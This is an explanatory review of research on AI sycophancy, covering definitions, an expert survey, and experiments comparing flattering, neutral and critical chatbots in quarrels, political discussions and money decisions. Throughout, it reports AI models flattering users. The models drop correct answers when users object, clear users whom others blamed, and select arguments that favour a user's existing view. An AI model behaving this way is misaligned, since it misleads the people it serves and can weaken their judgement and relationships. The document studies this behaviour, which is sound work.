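# Do People and Institutions Prefer AI Advisers That Flatter Them to Ones That Tell the Truth?

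## What flattery, truthfulness and preference mean here

An AI assistant, or chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, is a computer program that answers questions and carries out requests in ordinary language. It runs on a large language model, which its makers first train on enormous amounts of text to continue a piece of writing, and then train further to give answers people find helpful. AI sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with, validate or praise the person using it more than the facts warrant. Part of the worry is that people may like agreement more than accuracy, so companies that build what people like may end up building assistants that flatter them.

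Many people now take advice from these programs. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reported more than one billion ChatGPT users and listed practical guidance among the leading uses, along with writing and information-seeking. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that about half of US adults use chatbots, about a quarter use them daily, and one in ten uses them for emotional support. Anthropic, which makes Claude, sampled a million conversations for *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026). In roughly 6% of them, people asked what they should do in their own lives, mostly about health, work, relationships or money.

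In a Pew Research Center poll, 28% of all US adults said they use chatbots for health questions because the answer comes quickly, 22% because it costs little or nothing, and 18% because they feel uncomfortable talking about the subject. Some people in Anthropic's sample wrote that they could not reach or afford a professional, so their alternative to the assistant may be no adviser at all.

### Flattery about facts and flattery about people

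*Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) traces the word "sycophant" to a Greek compound of "fig" and "to show", and notes that the older meaning assumes a human being who fawns to gain favour. Most AI researchers have dropped this motive and look only for a pattern in the model's answers.

Factual sycophancy is agreeing with a checkable claim that is false, or abandoning a correct answer once the user objects. For example, a user writes that Nice is the capital of France, and the assistant agrees. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) defines this formally, where *c* is the user's claim, *y* is the assistant's answer and *y\** is the correct answer. Agreement is sycophantic when *y* = *c* but *y\** ≠ *c*, and genuine when all three are the same. The paper counts a case only if the model answers correctly when asked the same question without the user's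 opinion. This excludes cases where the model shares the user's mistake because it doesn't know the answer.

Much advice has no *y\** to compare it with. When someone asks how to handle a difficult coworker, for example, nobody can look up whether the coworker is difficult. Social sycophancy is the affirmation of a user's actions, viewpoint or self-image, whether or not there is a fact to check. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) defines it using the sociological concept of "face", the self-image a person tries to keep up in front of others. An assistant can protect a user's face by praising and reassuring them, but also by hedging, avoiding firm recommendations or accepting a premise it should challenge.

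One example comes from a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and ask whether they were in the wrong. One user had left bags of rubbish hanging on a branch in a park with no bins. The forum answered that visitors to a park without bins are expected to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, praised the user's intention to clean up.

Cheng and colleagues had no correct answers to check against, so they compared the models with people. On open questions about personal problems, eight models from 2024 and 2025 offered emotional validation 76% of the time, while human advisers did so 22% of the time. This gap is hard to interpret because an assistant that reassures more often than the people in the sample may be kinder, more flattering, or both, and the researchers decline to treat the human answers as correct. The forum posts are a firmer test. When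 the forum had judged the writer to be at fault, the models cleared the writer in 42% of cases on average.

Warmth, meaning a friendly and caring manner, is distinct from either kind of sycophancy. An adviser can disagree warmly, as when a doctor gently tells a patient that the treatment has failed, or agree without warmth, as when a clerk curtly approves a mistaken form. Warmth and sycophancy tend to occur together, since training a model to be warmer can also make it more sycophantic. But a study that compares a friendly flatterer with a cold truth-teller cannot show whether people were responding to the warmth or the flattery.

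AI flattery also differs from human flattery in its setting. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) describes it as one-way, since users rarely flatter the assistant back, and as reactive, since it usually appears only after the user has revealed an opinion or a feeling. It also tends to happen in private, so there are normally no bystanders to notice it, as some courtiers can when another flatters the king.

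### What researchers agree on

Researchers have used the word "sycophancy" for all of these behaviours, and their results are not always consistent. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers and classified the behaviours in them by target and openness. The target is either the user's position, which may be a checkable claim or a matter of opinion, or the user as a person, meaning their abilities or feelings. An assistant can agree or praise openly, or it can get much the same effect by leaving out counter-evidence or softening criticism. This gives eight categories, but 44 of the 70 papers studied the same one, open agreement with a user's checkable error. Only one paper studied quiet deference to a user's supposed competence.

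The kind of flattery a test measures can change which model looks bad. SycEval, which measures whether a model changes its answer after the user objects, found Google's Gemini the most sycophantic of three models. Cheng and colleagues' test, which measures how much a model protects the user's self-image, found Gemini the least sycophantic of eight. The tests used different versions, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash, which may explain some of the reversal. But a model can also keep to a correct answer in arithmetic when the user objects and still tell people that the other person is at fault in their quarrels.

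Ye and colleagues then asked 106 researchers, each with at least one paper on sycophancy or a related subject, to rate 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). These are some of the average scores:

| Behaviour of the assistant | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Changes a correct answer to an incorrect one when the user objects | +2.1 |
| Selects information to support the user's stated opinion | +1.7 |
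| Praises the user without warrant | +1.7 |
| Affirms the user's feelings whether or not that is appropriate | +1.4 |
| Leaves out feedback that could hurt the user's feelings | +0.4 |
| Uses deferential language | +0.2 |
| Has a generally positive tone, not directed at the user | −0.6 |

The experts rated siding with a user's position as sycophantic, whether the assistant did it openly or quietly. Openness did matter when the behaviour was aimed at the user as a person. They rated gushing praise as sycophantic, but tactful silence as barely so. They rated a cheerful tone as not sycophantic, which supports treating warmth separately from sycophancy.

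The ranking of the 24 behaviours is very stable across the whole group, but individual raters disagreed a lot. Only about 18% of the variation in individual ratings came from differences between the behaviours. The rest came from differences between raters and from noise.

The experts agreed more on general statements. They write papers about sycophancy, so it is not very surprising that 94% agreed it is a significant problem in current systems. Most (89%) blamed training on human feedback, and 75% agreed that users prefer sycophantic responses. The last figure shows what researchers believe about users, and only evidence from users can show whether that belief is correct.

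### When flattery and truth conflict

When a user is right about a factual question, a correct answer also agrees with them, so the assistant can please and inform them at once. Flattery and truth conflict only when the user is mistaken, because a correct answer must then disagree with them. So if people in an experiment like an agreeing answer, that is weak evidence that they prefer flattery to truth unless they were wrong to begin with.

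Not every test respects this. SycEval, as Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, explains, counts some switches to the user's side as sycophancy even when the user is right. It labels these "progressive", and uses "regressive" for a switch towards a user's error. A progressive switch may be a bad sign about how the model reached its answer, but it leaves the user with the truth. (Ye and colleagues gloss the same two labels differently, which rather supports their complaint about the state of the vocabulary.)

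Some arithmetic shows what is at stake. Suppose a person answers 100 yes/no questions and gets 70 right. An adviser who always agrees will also get 70 right. A better adviser gets 85 right and makes mistakes that have nothing to do with the user's. On average the answers fall out like this:

| | Adviser who always agrees | Independent adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Right and agrees | 70 | 59.5 |
| Wrong but agrees | 30 | 4.5 |
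| Right but disagrees | 0 | 25.5 |
| Wrong and disagrees | 0 | 10.5 |
| Total right | 70 | 85 |

The independent adviser corrects 85% of the user's 30 mistakes (25.5) and wrongly contradicts 15% of the user's 70 right answers (10.5), for a total of 36 disagreements. A user who follows the adviser every time ends up with 15 more right answers but is contradicted 36 times, about 10 of them wrongly. Someone who remembers those 10 could easily decide that the adviser is unreliable as well as unpleasant.

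The user also learns something when the independent adviser agrees, because the shared answer is then right in 59.5 cases out of 64, or 93%. When the flatterer agrees, the user's answer is still 70% likely to be right, the same as before they asked.

Disagreement is not a virtue in itself. An adviser who contradicted the user on every question would be right only 30 times. Some deference is reasonable, because the opinion of a person who is right 70% of the time is evidence. An adviser who is 85% sure of an answer and then hears the user say the opposite should become less sure, at about 71%, but keep the answer. Atwell and colleagues, whose proposal Ye and colleagues review, similarly define sycophancy as moving further towards the user's view than a rational observer would on the same evidence. Their definition has the advantage of applying even where the truth is uncertain, though somebody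 has to decide how far a rational observer would have moved.

The figure of 36 depends on the two sets of mistakes being unrelated. If the adviser went wrong only on questions that the user also got wrong, there would be 15 disagreements, and the adviser would be right in all of them. If the adviser went wrong only on questions that the user got right, there would be 45 disagreements, and the adviser would be wrong in 15 of them. People and advisers probably get many of the same hard questions wrong, so corrections would be rarer and more trustworthy than in the table.

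### Ways of finding out what people prefer

The simplest way to measure preference is to ask people what they want from an adviser in general, before they see any particular advice. Their answer is a stated preference. But someone who says "I want the truth" is probably imagining that the adviser is right and that the mistakes are other people's. They aren't thinking of the 10 wrong contradictions, or of how unpleasant the 25 right ones would be to hear.

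A rated preference is the score people give to an answer or an adviser they have just met. They have felt any sting the answer carries, but they usually still do not know the correct answer. If the user in the 100-question example marks each answer by whether it matches their own, the flatterer scores 100 and the better adviser scores 64. Users who simply believe their own answers are correct would mark this way, even if they are not vain. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) warns for related reasons against judging assistants by user approval alone, and compares how assistants score on standard tests of sycophancy with how people experience the same assistants. Batzner and colleagues complained that the research had left out a separate question, whether users recognise flattery when they meet it. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) offers a questionnaire for measuring this.

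Chosen preference is which adviser people pick, return to or pay for when they have alternatives. Experiments measure it in different ways. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, then selected the one they most wanted to continue with. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) collected ratings of usefulness and enjoyment, then asked participants whether they wanted the same chatbot or a different one for a future task. It gave some of them the one they chose, which gives people a reason to answer carefully. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) asked people how likely they were to use a model again, which is closer to a rating because the answer didn't commit them to anything.

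Choices are an imperfect measure of preference too. Outside the laboratory, people also choose by price, speed and habit, and many have never tried a second assistant. In an organisation, the choice may not belong to one person, because a manager buys the system, staff consult it, and customers live with the resulting decisions.

Finally, researchers can tell people the correct answer and then ask which adviser they would endorse. This comes closest to measuring what people would want if they were fully informed, and it separates those who mistook flattery for accuracy from those who like flattery anyway. It works only for questions with a known correct answer, which excludes most questions about quarrels and careers. Hindsight can also distort people's judgment, because an adviser who is right 85% of the time will look bad to someone who sees only a wrong answer.

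The four measures can give different results for the same person. Anthropic gives the example of someone who wants to quit a job tomorrow without a plan, and whose assistant says this "sounds like the right call". If a survey had asked her, she might well have said she wanted frank advice. That evening she is relieved by the answer and gives it top marks. She comes back the next week, perhaps for the reassurance or because the app is already on her phone. Six months later, still out of work, she may wish that someone had argued with her.

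## How people rate AI that agrees with them

When asked what they want from AI, people most often say the truth. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed answers from 1,500 people across 75 countries, taken from PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. Each person imagined giving an AI model principles to follow in every task, and described in two to five sentences how it should and should not behave. Truthfulness came up in 49% of the answers, followed by friendliness and care (23%), usefulness (22%), politeness (22%) and safety (21%).

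These figures cover only what people thought to mention, and people rarely ask for things they take for granted, so the other 51% weren't asking for falsehoods. PRISM also has a more direct measure. Before talking to any model, participants rated the importance of several qualities from 0 to 100. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reports an average of 89 for factual and informative answers and 90 for helpful and relevant ones. The lowest average was 54, for answers that reflect the person's own values or culture.

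Hardly anyone asked for flattery. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale searched the 1,500 answers for a list of values that included self-respect and social recognition, and found no request for either. About 18% of respondents objected to AI that takes sides or tries to sway its users. Still, a few asked for comfort in terms that leave little room for criticism. One wanted the AI to make people feel "that their opinion matters", and another thought that "a false compassion would go a long way".

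People also meant different things by truth. Most wrote only a word such as "factual" or "accurate", but others asked for cited sources, expert consensus, all sides of a question, or unpopular facts. One participant asked a model whether COVID vaccines were safe and considered the correct replies to be propaganda. Someone like this can sincerely ask for the truth and still judge an answer by whether it matches their existing beliefs.

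### What the same people rewarded

After the survey, most PRISM participants held about six conversations. Up to four models answered the first message of each conversation, and the participant scored every answer from 1 to 100. Chen and colleagues used 29,347 of these scores to see what people scored highly when they could compare several answers to the same question.

Of the features measured, length was most strongly related to the score. Answers one standard deviation longer scored 5.6 points higher, after allowing for which model wrote them. Refusals and disclaimers were associated with scores 2.1 points lower. Participants also thought longer answers were more factual, but a rough count of an answer's concrete details, such as numbers and names, had almost no relation to how factual they thought it was.

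People who said they cared more about a quality, such as factual accuracy, gave higher scores to models that *other participants* saw as strong on it. So their scores did reflect their stated priorities, even though they did not respond more strongly to the researchers' text-based measure of that quality.

The raters had little means of checking whether those models really were more factual. When Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked 50 of the conversations, they found 12 answers that contained factual claims, and 9 of those answers had at least one error. In two cases, the participant had picked the answer with the most mistakes. The sample is tiny and the models are old, but people who want the truth can clearly still reward an error without noticing it.

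Participants' explanations of their choices also differed from what they had said in the survey. After each conversation, they rated how much each quality had counted in their choice of the best answer. Factuality averaged 79, down from 89 in the survey, while reflecting their values rose from 54 to 67. Part of this shift comes from the study's design, which made about 60% of the conversations about values or controversial topics. Participants could also mark a quality as not applicable, which they did most often for values and diversity of viewpoints, so the average of 67 excludes many conversations where values didn't matter.

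None of this is direct evidence about flattery, because PRISM did not vary how far the models agreed with people. That takes an experiment.

### Siding with the user in a quarrel

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, published in *Science* in March 2026, contains three such experiments, with 2,405 participants in the United States. The researchers registered their analysis plans in advance. Before the experiments, they measured how often 11 models from 2024 and 2025 endorse what users have done or plan to do. The headline figure, that AI endorsed users' actions "49% more often than humans", comes from this measurement.

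The figure is easy to misread. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* took it as a ratio and wrote that a chatbot is "49 percent more likely than a human" to affirm a person's view. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* read the underlying chart in percentage points. On open advice questions, human advisers endorsed the person's action 39% of the time, and the models averaged "48%" more. In percentage points, that puts the models at 87%, whereas a ratio would put them at about 58%.

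The chart supports percentage points. It labels each model's bar with the difference from the human baseline, and it does the same for a set of forum posts where the human baseline is zero. No ratio to zero exists, so those labels can only be points. On advice questions, then, the models endorsed people more than twice as often as human advisers did. (The 49 looks like the average of the three tests in the paper, which gave 48, 51 and 47.)

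However, the 87% figure covers only answers that openly endorsed or rejected what the person did. For the median model, that was 885 of 3,027 answers, so most answers did not openly take a side.

The other two tests used actions that people had reason to criticise. On 2,000 posts where a Reddit forum had blamed the writer, the models cleared the writer 51% of the time. The Decoder reports that this rate ranged from 18% for Gemini to 79% for Qwen, a Chinese model. On statements about harmful or dishonest acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto some work, the models endorsed the act in 47% of the answers that took a side.

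The experiments then tested how people respond to this. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four quarrels in which the Reddit forum had blamed the writer, and each read a single reply. The flattering replies were GPT-4o's originals, which said the writer was not at fault. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* explains that the researchers made the critical replies by having GPT-4o rewrite the flattering ones in the same style but with the forum's verdict and arguments. This is a careful comparison, because a forum user's own critical reply would have differed in much more than its verdict.

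In the third experiment, participants recalled a quarrel from their own lives and discussed it for eight rounds with a live model. The researchers instructed the model to treat the participant's actions as either justified or unjustified.

The table gives the effect of receiving the flattering version, in points on a scale from 1 to 7 (0 to 7 for trust).

| | Imagined quarrel, tone varied | Imagined quarrel, "human" or "AI" label varied | Own quarrel, live chat |
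|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Quality of the answer | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of returning | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's morals | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the quarrel | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants rated the flattering answers 9 to 15% higher in quality. Where the paper gives percentages for the other ratings, trust was 6 to 9% higher and the likelihood of returning was 13% higher. These percentages compare average scores, so the last figure doesn't mean that 13% more people would come back. In the live chat, the 13% was a gain of 0.61 points, which implies that the critical model averaged about 4.7 out of 7. That is above the midpoint of 4, even though participants had received eight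 rounds of criticism for their behavior.

The answers had a larger effect on how people saw the quarrel. Participants who received flattery rated the adviser higher, but they were also much surer that they were in the right and less willing to apologise or make amends. When participants wrote letters to the other person in the quarrel, 75% of those who had received critical answers apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattering ones.

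The second experiment tested whether people respond this way only to machines. AI wrote every reply, but the researchers told some participants that a person had written theirs. Participants rated the supposedly human replies 0.64 points higher in quality and 1.09 points higher in moral trust. The human label therefore raised moral trust more than flattery did, but it did not detectably affect how much the reply changed people's view of the quarrel.

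### Critical, neutral and default advisers

The live chat has a weakness as a test of flattery against truth, because its critical model had instructions to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever the user said. The researchers deliberately asked for ambiguous quarrels, and nobody judged who was at fault. Some participants had presumably behaved quite well, so for them the critical model was the inaccurate adviser and they had good reason to prefer the other one. The imagined quarrels are a better test because the forum had at least agreed that the writer was wrong.

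All three experiments also lack a neutral group. The researchers had found that people often read a neutral answer as quiet approval, so they compared only approval with disapproval. The gap in ratings could therefore arise because people like approval, because they dislike disapproval, or both. If dislike of disapproval explains the whole gap, an adviser could stop flattering people without lowering its ratings, as long as it didn't condemn them.

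Two of the political experiments in PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* include a chatbot with no special instructions as a middle option. The most useful comparison of ratings comes from *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, by Wajiha Naveed and Brandon Fain.

They made four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model. The default version had no added instructions. The "objective" version put accuracy ahead of agreement and held its position unless the user gave it a real reason to change. A mildly flattering version affirmed the user first and raised any concerns gently. A strongly flattering version agreed with the user even when it had doubts, and backed down whenever the user objected. Standard tests show how far apart the versions were:

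| | Objective | Default | Mildly flattering | Strongly flattering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on knowledge questions, no pressure | 53.0% | 54.3% | 53.6% | 53.6% |
| Correct on a different test, after a user argued for another answer | 81.9% | 59.6% | 44.7% | 8.7% |
| Cleared both sides of the same quarrel | 19.4% | 24.6% | 40.7% | 62.7% |

The first row shows that the four versions had about the same knowledge, but they used it differently when someone pressured them. In the last row, the model read each side's account of the same quarrel separately, and the strongly flattering version usually told both parties that they had done nothing wrong.

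Next, 200 people in the United States each talked with one of the versions about a four-day working week, a ban on single-use plastics, and stronger moderation of social media. They rated the objective version lowest. After statistical adjustment, it scored 0.78 points below the default on a five-point scale for treating their view with respect, 0.64 below for satisfaction and 0.52 below for trust. People were still fairly satisfied with the objective version, which had an unadjusted average of 3.76 for satisfaction, compared with 4.41 for the default.

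The two flattering versions scored no higher than the default on any of these measures. On its own, this result suggests that people rated the objective version lower for disagreeing but did not rate the AI higher for additional flattery.

However, the default version already flattered users quite a bit. On three sets of opinion questions with two possible answers, it sided with the user's stated view 72 to 80% of the time, compared with about 50% for an adviser that ignored that view. When users said they really liked a piece of work, the default praised it more than it otherwise would in about 95% of the comparisons that showed a difference, slightly more often than either version told to flatter. More flattery may therefore have had little room to improve the ratings. With only about 50 people per version, the study could also easily have missed a difference of a quarter of a point.

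The study's title refers to a gap between accuracy and approval, but the study measured the two separately. The accuracy figures come from test questions that the participants never saw. The topics they discussed have no correct answers, so they couldn't see the objective version stick to a fact while another version changed its answer to agree with them. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that the ratings can't show whether people would prefer a less accurate assistant if they saw its mistakes.

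Participants could see when the assistant argued with them, and this had some effect. Their confidence in their opinion fell in 13.9% of discussions with the objective version, compared with 3.6% with the default, but they changed their opinion about equally often with all four versions.

In a second experiment, 198 other people drafted two emails, one about a wrong delivery and one about noisy neighbours, and revised them with feedback from one of the versions. People who used the objective version added about 15 words to a draft, compared with about 9 for the default, but their final emails were no better, at least as graded by another AI model. The tasks were easy for most participants, who were largely native speakers. Still, if frank feedback brings no visible benefit, it isn't very surprising that people don't reward an adviser for being frank.

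### Agreement and tone

Besides disagreeing, the objective version was instructed to push back directly, skip unnecessary praise and keep its answers short, while the flattering versions were instructed to be warm and supportive. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that they cannot tell which of these differences lowered the ratings. The short answers may have contributed, given how strongly people in PRISM favoured longer ones.

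The first of the *Science* experiments separated tone from agreement by using both approving and critical replies in two styles, one plain and machine-like, the other casual and intimate, as from a close friend. Participants rated the approving replies higher in quality, and style made no reliable difference to those ratings. So agreement earns higher ratings even when the tone stays the same, at least when the question is whether the person behaved badly.

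Style did affect moral trust. In the plain style, approval raised moral trust by 0.61 points. The friendly style reduced this gain by an estimated 0.57 points, but the estimate is very uncertain, and the margin of error runs from roughly zero to more than a full point. A possible explanation for the reduction is that people become suspicious of an adviser that is both very friendly and entirely on their side.

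The University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* (2026) describes an experiment in which Yuan Sun and Ting Wang found something similar. Participants discussed self-driving cars with one of four chatbots. Two kept their original position, and two gradually moved towards the participant's. In each pair, one paid compliments and the other kept a neutral tone. When a chatbot changed its position and paid compliments, people grew sceptical and found it less genuine. When it changed its position in a neutral tone, they noticed the change much less, and many thought the chatbot was more authentic as a result.

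If this result holds more widely, obvious flattery is partly self-defeating, and flattery works best when people don't recognise it. Obvious flattery isn't always self-defeating, though. People rated the strongly flattering version of GPT-5.4-mini about as highly as the default, even though its makers had instructed it to be as warm and compliant as possible. One possible reason for the difference is that Sun and Wang's chatbots first stated a view and then dropped it, so participants had some evidence that the chatbot was giving in to them. They would not have that evidence with an assistant that agreed from its first sentence.

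In an older experiment, *Flattering to Deceive* (Carro, 2024), people answered factual questions with the help of either the standard ChatGPT or a version built to flatter. Participants who used the flattering version reported trusting it less and were less likely to keep using it when they no longer had to.

The difference in task probably explains much of the contrast with the results on quarrels. Someone guessing at a factual question wants information, so an assistant that repeats the guess is no use to them. They can also look up the answer and see that the assistant was wrong. Someone describing a quarrel has usually taken a side already and can't look up who was right. The flattering assistant in Carro's study was also crude by current standards, and a subtler one might have kept people's trust.

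Ratings may also depend on what users are asked. A person could like a validating chatbot more and still feel they learned more from a challenging one. Which chatbot a company favoured would then depend on whether it asked users if they enjoyed the conversation or what they learned from it.

### Whether people knew what they were rating

Three-quarters of the researchers in Ye and colleagues' survey agreed that users prefer sycophantic responses. The experiments on quarrels support them if "prefer" means "rate higher". They don't establish the stronger claim that people prefer flattery *to the truth*. For that, participants would have to rate the agreeable answer higher even when they knew the other was accurate, and no one in these experiments knew which answer was accurate.

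The evidence suggests instead that many of them took the flattery for an honest opinion. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* reports that people in the live chat described the flattering model as "objective", "fair" or free from bias about as often as they did the critical one. In the experiment with human and AI labels, flattery had a stronger effect on people who thought the adviser was objective. These people may have wanted the truth, as the survey respondents said they did, and believed they were getting it.

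This explanation is a little too generous to the raters. In the live chat, the flattering model rarely invited people to consider how the other person in the quarrel might see things, while the critical model did so much more often. Participants could notice this one-sidedness without knowing who was at fault, yet they still rated the flattering model higher for quality. Some may have wanted something other than good advice. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, most people preferred the flattering assistant because it made them feel understood, not because they thought its advice was better.

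## What people choose when they can compare advisers

Most people in the rating experiments tried only one assistant, and rating it highly didn't commit them to using it. Someone who scores a flattering assistant highly might still leave it after trying a franker one. Two studies from May 2026 let people try more than one assistant and then asked which they wanted, and the results seem to conflict. In one, a majority picked the flattering assistant, but in the other, people were slightly less keen on a chatbot when it flattered them more.

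### Choosing among three assistants

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues report five preregistered studies with 3,075 people in the United States. In the last study, 500 people discussed a personal situation for three turns with each of three assistants, labelled only A, B and C, then picked one to continue with. All three ran on GPT-4o and had the same instructions about tone. The flattering assistant supported the person's view, the neutral one offered several perspectives without taking a side, and the challenging one questioned the person's reasoning.

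The flattering assistant got 54.6% of the votes, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance. Neither of the other two got more than about a quarter. Neither the topic nor the order in which people tried the assistants made a detectable difference.

People who chose the flattering assistant were more likely than the others to say that their choice made them feel understood. They were about as likely to say that it gave the most useful advice, so they probably didn't think they were trading good advice for comfort. People who chose the challenging assistant more often said that it gave the most objective advice, but objectivity won fewer votes than feeling understood did.

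A trial of only three turns probably favours the assistant that demands least of the user, because having your reasoning challenged is unpleasant immediately, while any benefit may take days to appear. The vote also had no consequences for the people who cast it.

Two of the other studies show that the flattering assistant offered support that people said they mostly wanted from friends and family. The researchers asked 228 people how much they would value different kinds of support, either from an AI or from someone close to them. People wanted understanding and recognition of their strengths much more from friends and family than from AI, by 0.77 and 0.64 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how much people typically differ from one another. A difference of 0.2 is usually called small and 0.8 large.) People valued practical advice about equally from both.

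Another 391 people then discussed a situation with either the flattering or the neutral assistant. Those who used the flattering one rated it higher for understanding (by 0.54 standard deviations) and for recognising their strengths (by 0.73), but no higher for practical advice and new perspectives. People said they looked to friends for comfort and to AI for information, but most of those who could choose an AI picked the one that was better at comforting them.

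### Three weeks with the same assistant

People might enjoy flattery for three turns but tire of it after a month. To test this, Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 people to the flattering, neutral or challenging assistant, or to no assistant, for three weeks. People with an assistant had 12 conversations on topics they picked from a list. The list focused on plans that might be unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, because uncritical support for them could do harm.

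Throughout the three weeks, people rated their conversations with the flattering assistant as more helpful than those with the neutral one, felt better after them, and were more inclined to act on the advice. Their sense that the flattering assistant understood them also grew slightly over that time, and faster than it did with the neutral assistant.

Each week, the researchers also asked people whether they would rather take a personal problem to their assistant or to close friends and family. People still tended to prefer friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale with the flattering assistant than with the neutral one. The shift was associated with feeling understood, but not with feeling more certain about what to do.

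People with the flattering assistant also ended the study a little less satisfied with their social lives, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 for the neutral group. The researchers think this is because people compared their friends with the assistant. People in the neutral group felt 0.56 points better understood by other people than by the assistant, compared with only 0.13 points in the flattering group. In a separate experiment with 592 people, a single conversation with the flattering assistant made people expect that getting a friend, partner or relative to understand them would take slightly more effort. It also made them feel more strongly that they had talked about the problem enough.

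These effects are small, at about 0.2 standard deviations, and several other plausible effects did not appear. People with the flattering assistant spent about as much time with others as the neutral group did, felt about as well understood by other people, and were about as willing to admit that they might be wrong. They were no more likely to rate themselves above the average person, and their emotional well-being was no different.

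An additional study of quarrels, with 1,099 people, also had a null result. Those who had talked to the flattering assistant blamed the other person no more than those who had talked to the neutral one, and were no less able to see the other side. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* had found that flattery left people surer they were right, but it compared flattery with criticism. The two studies measured different things, so they don't contradict each other. Still, some of the effect in the earlier experiments may have come from criticism making people think again.

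About 16% of the people with an assistant did not complete all 12 conversations, and the rate did not differ detectably between the three assistants. People whose assistant argued with them therefore didn't abandon it in large numbers. But participants were paid to finish, so this is weak evidence about what they would do at home.

### More flattery than the default

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, the economists John Conlon and Peter Schwardmann gave 1,510 US adults ten decisions each from a set of 30. These included how to split $1,000 between savings and shares, how much money to send to a stranger, how large a tax bill would be, and how many dull counting jobs to do for pay. Most of the decisions were for real money.

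Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then either decided without help or talked to a chatbot for about three minutes before deciding. In some tasks, the chatbot's only instruction was to be friendly and concise, which made it behave much like ordinary consumer chatbots. In others, it was also told to help people feel confident about their leaning and their reasons. Everyone used both versions over the ten tasks, without being told about the difference.

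After each conversation, participants rated the chatbot and said whether they wanted the same one again. The researchers honored that choice for a random 1% of participants.

People did not prefer the more flattering version. They rated it 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on a five-point scale, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, against an average of 65%. That last difference is uncertain, with a margin of error running from about three points to zero. More importantly, even the zero end of that range leaves almost no room for a preference for more flattery.

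People cared more about which model they were talking to than about how much it flattered them. Half of the conversations used GPT-4o and half used GPT-5.2, a newer model. Participants were 5.6 points more likely to want to use GPT-5.2 again than GPT-4o, nearly four times the effect of the extra flattery.

### A flattering adviser that still informs

Even the default version in this experiment tended to favour the person's existing view. Conlon and Schwardmann listed the arguments on each side of every decision and had another AI model identify which ones the chatbot raised. On average, 62% of the arguments the default version raised supported the way the person was already leaning, compared with 77% when it was given the extra instruction. The default version also agreed more than it disagreed, and flattered more than it criticised, in all 30 tasks.

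One would expect such an adviser to push people further in the direction they already favoured. To test this, the researchers compared people who initially leaned towards a high answer, such as sending a stranger a lot of money, with people who leaned towards a low one. If talking to the chatbot changes the first group's average answer by *a* and the second's by *b*, the gap between them changes by *a* − *b*. A positive result means the groups polarised, and a negative one means they moved closer together.

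For the default version, *a* was −0.113 standard deviations and *b* was +0.103, so the conversations shrank the gap by 0.216. That is roughly a fifth of the gap without a chatbot, which was about 1.03. The table compares both versions with no chatbot, in standard deviations except for the first row.

| | Default version | More flattering version |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments raised that supported the person's leaning | 62% | 77% |
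| Gap between the two sides | −0.22 | −0.03 |
| Size of errors, where there was a correct answer | −0.12 | −0.10 |
| Certainty of having chosen well, where there was no correct answer | +0.13 | +0.20 |

The extra flattery removed nearly all of the narrowing, though it did not drive people further apart than they would have been without a chatbot. It also made people more certain. It is unclear whether it made their answers less accurate, because the −0.10 shrinks to −0.04 after adjustment for differences between people and tasks.

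The main estimate, a narrowing of 0.22, needs correcting because three of the 30 tasks offered only two options, and more random answers on such tasks tend to bring the two sides together. When Conlon and Schwardmann replaced the answers on those tasks with people's confidence in them, the narrowing fell to about 0.14. But the result does not depend on a few unusual tasks. The two sides moved closer together in 25 tasks and clearly apart in only one, which asked what people would pay for two bags of coffee.

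The researchers think people have usually already thought of the arguments on their own side, so the 38% of arguments that go the other way are more likely to be new to them and count for more. In the task about counting jobs, for example, one person was leaning towards taking on many. The default version said this could earn more money but warned that repetitive work often feels longer than expected. Another person, who was leaning towards only a few jobs, talked to the more flattering version, which called this sensible and never mentioned the money they would be giving up.

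Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 researchers, mostly in economics, psychology and computer science, and 85% correctly predicted that the chatbot would be sycophantic. But 82% thought that a sycophantic chatbot would push people further apart. Only six predicted the actual pattern, in which the default version brings people together and extra flattery works against this.

The default version therefore both flattered and informed people. Those who preferred it to the more flattering version chose the more informative adviser, whether or not they knew it.

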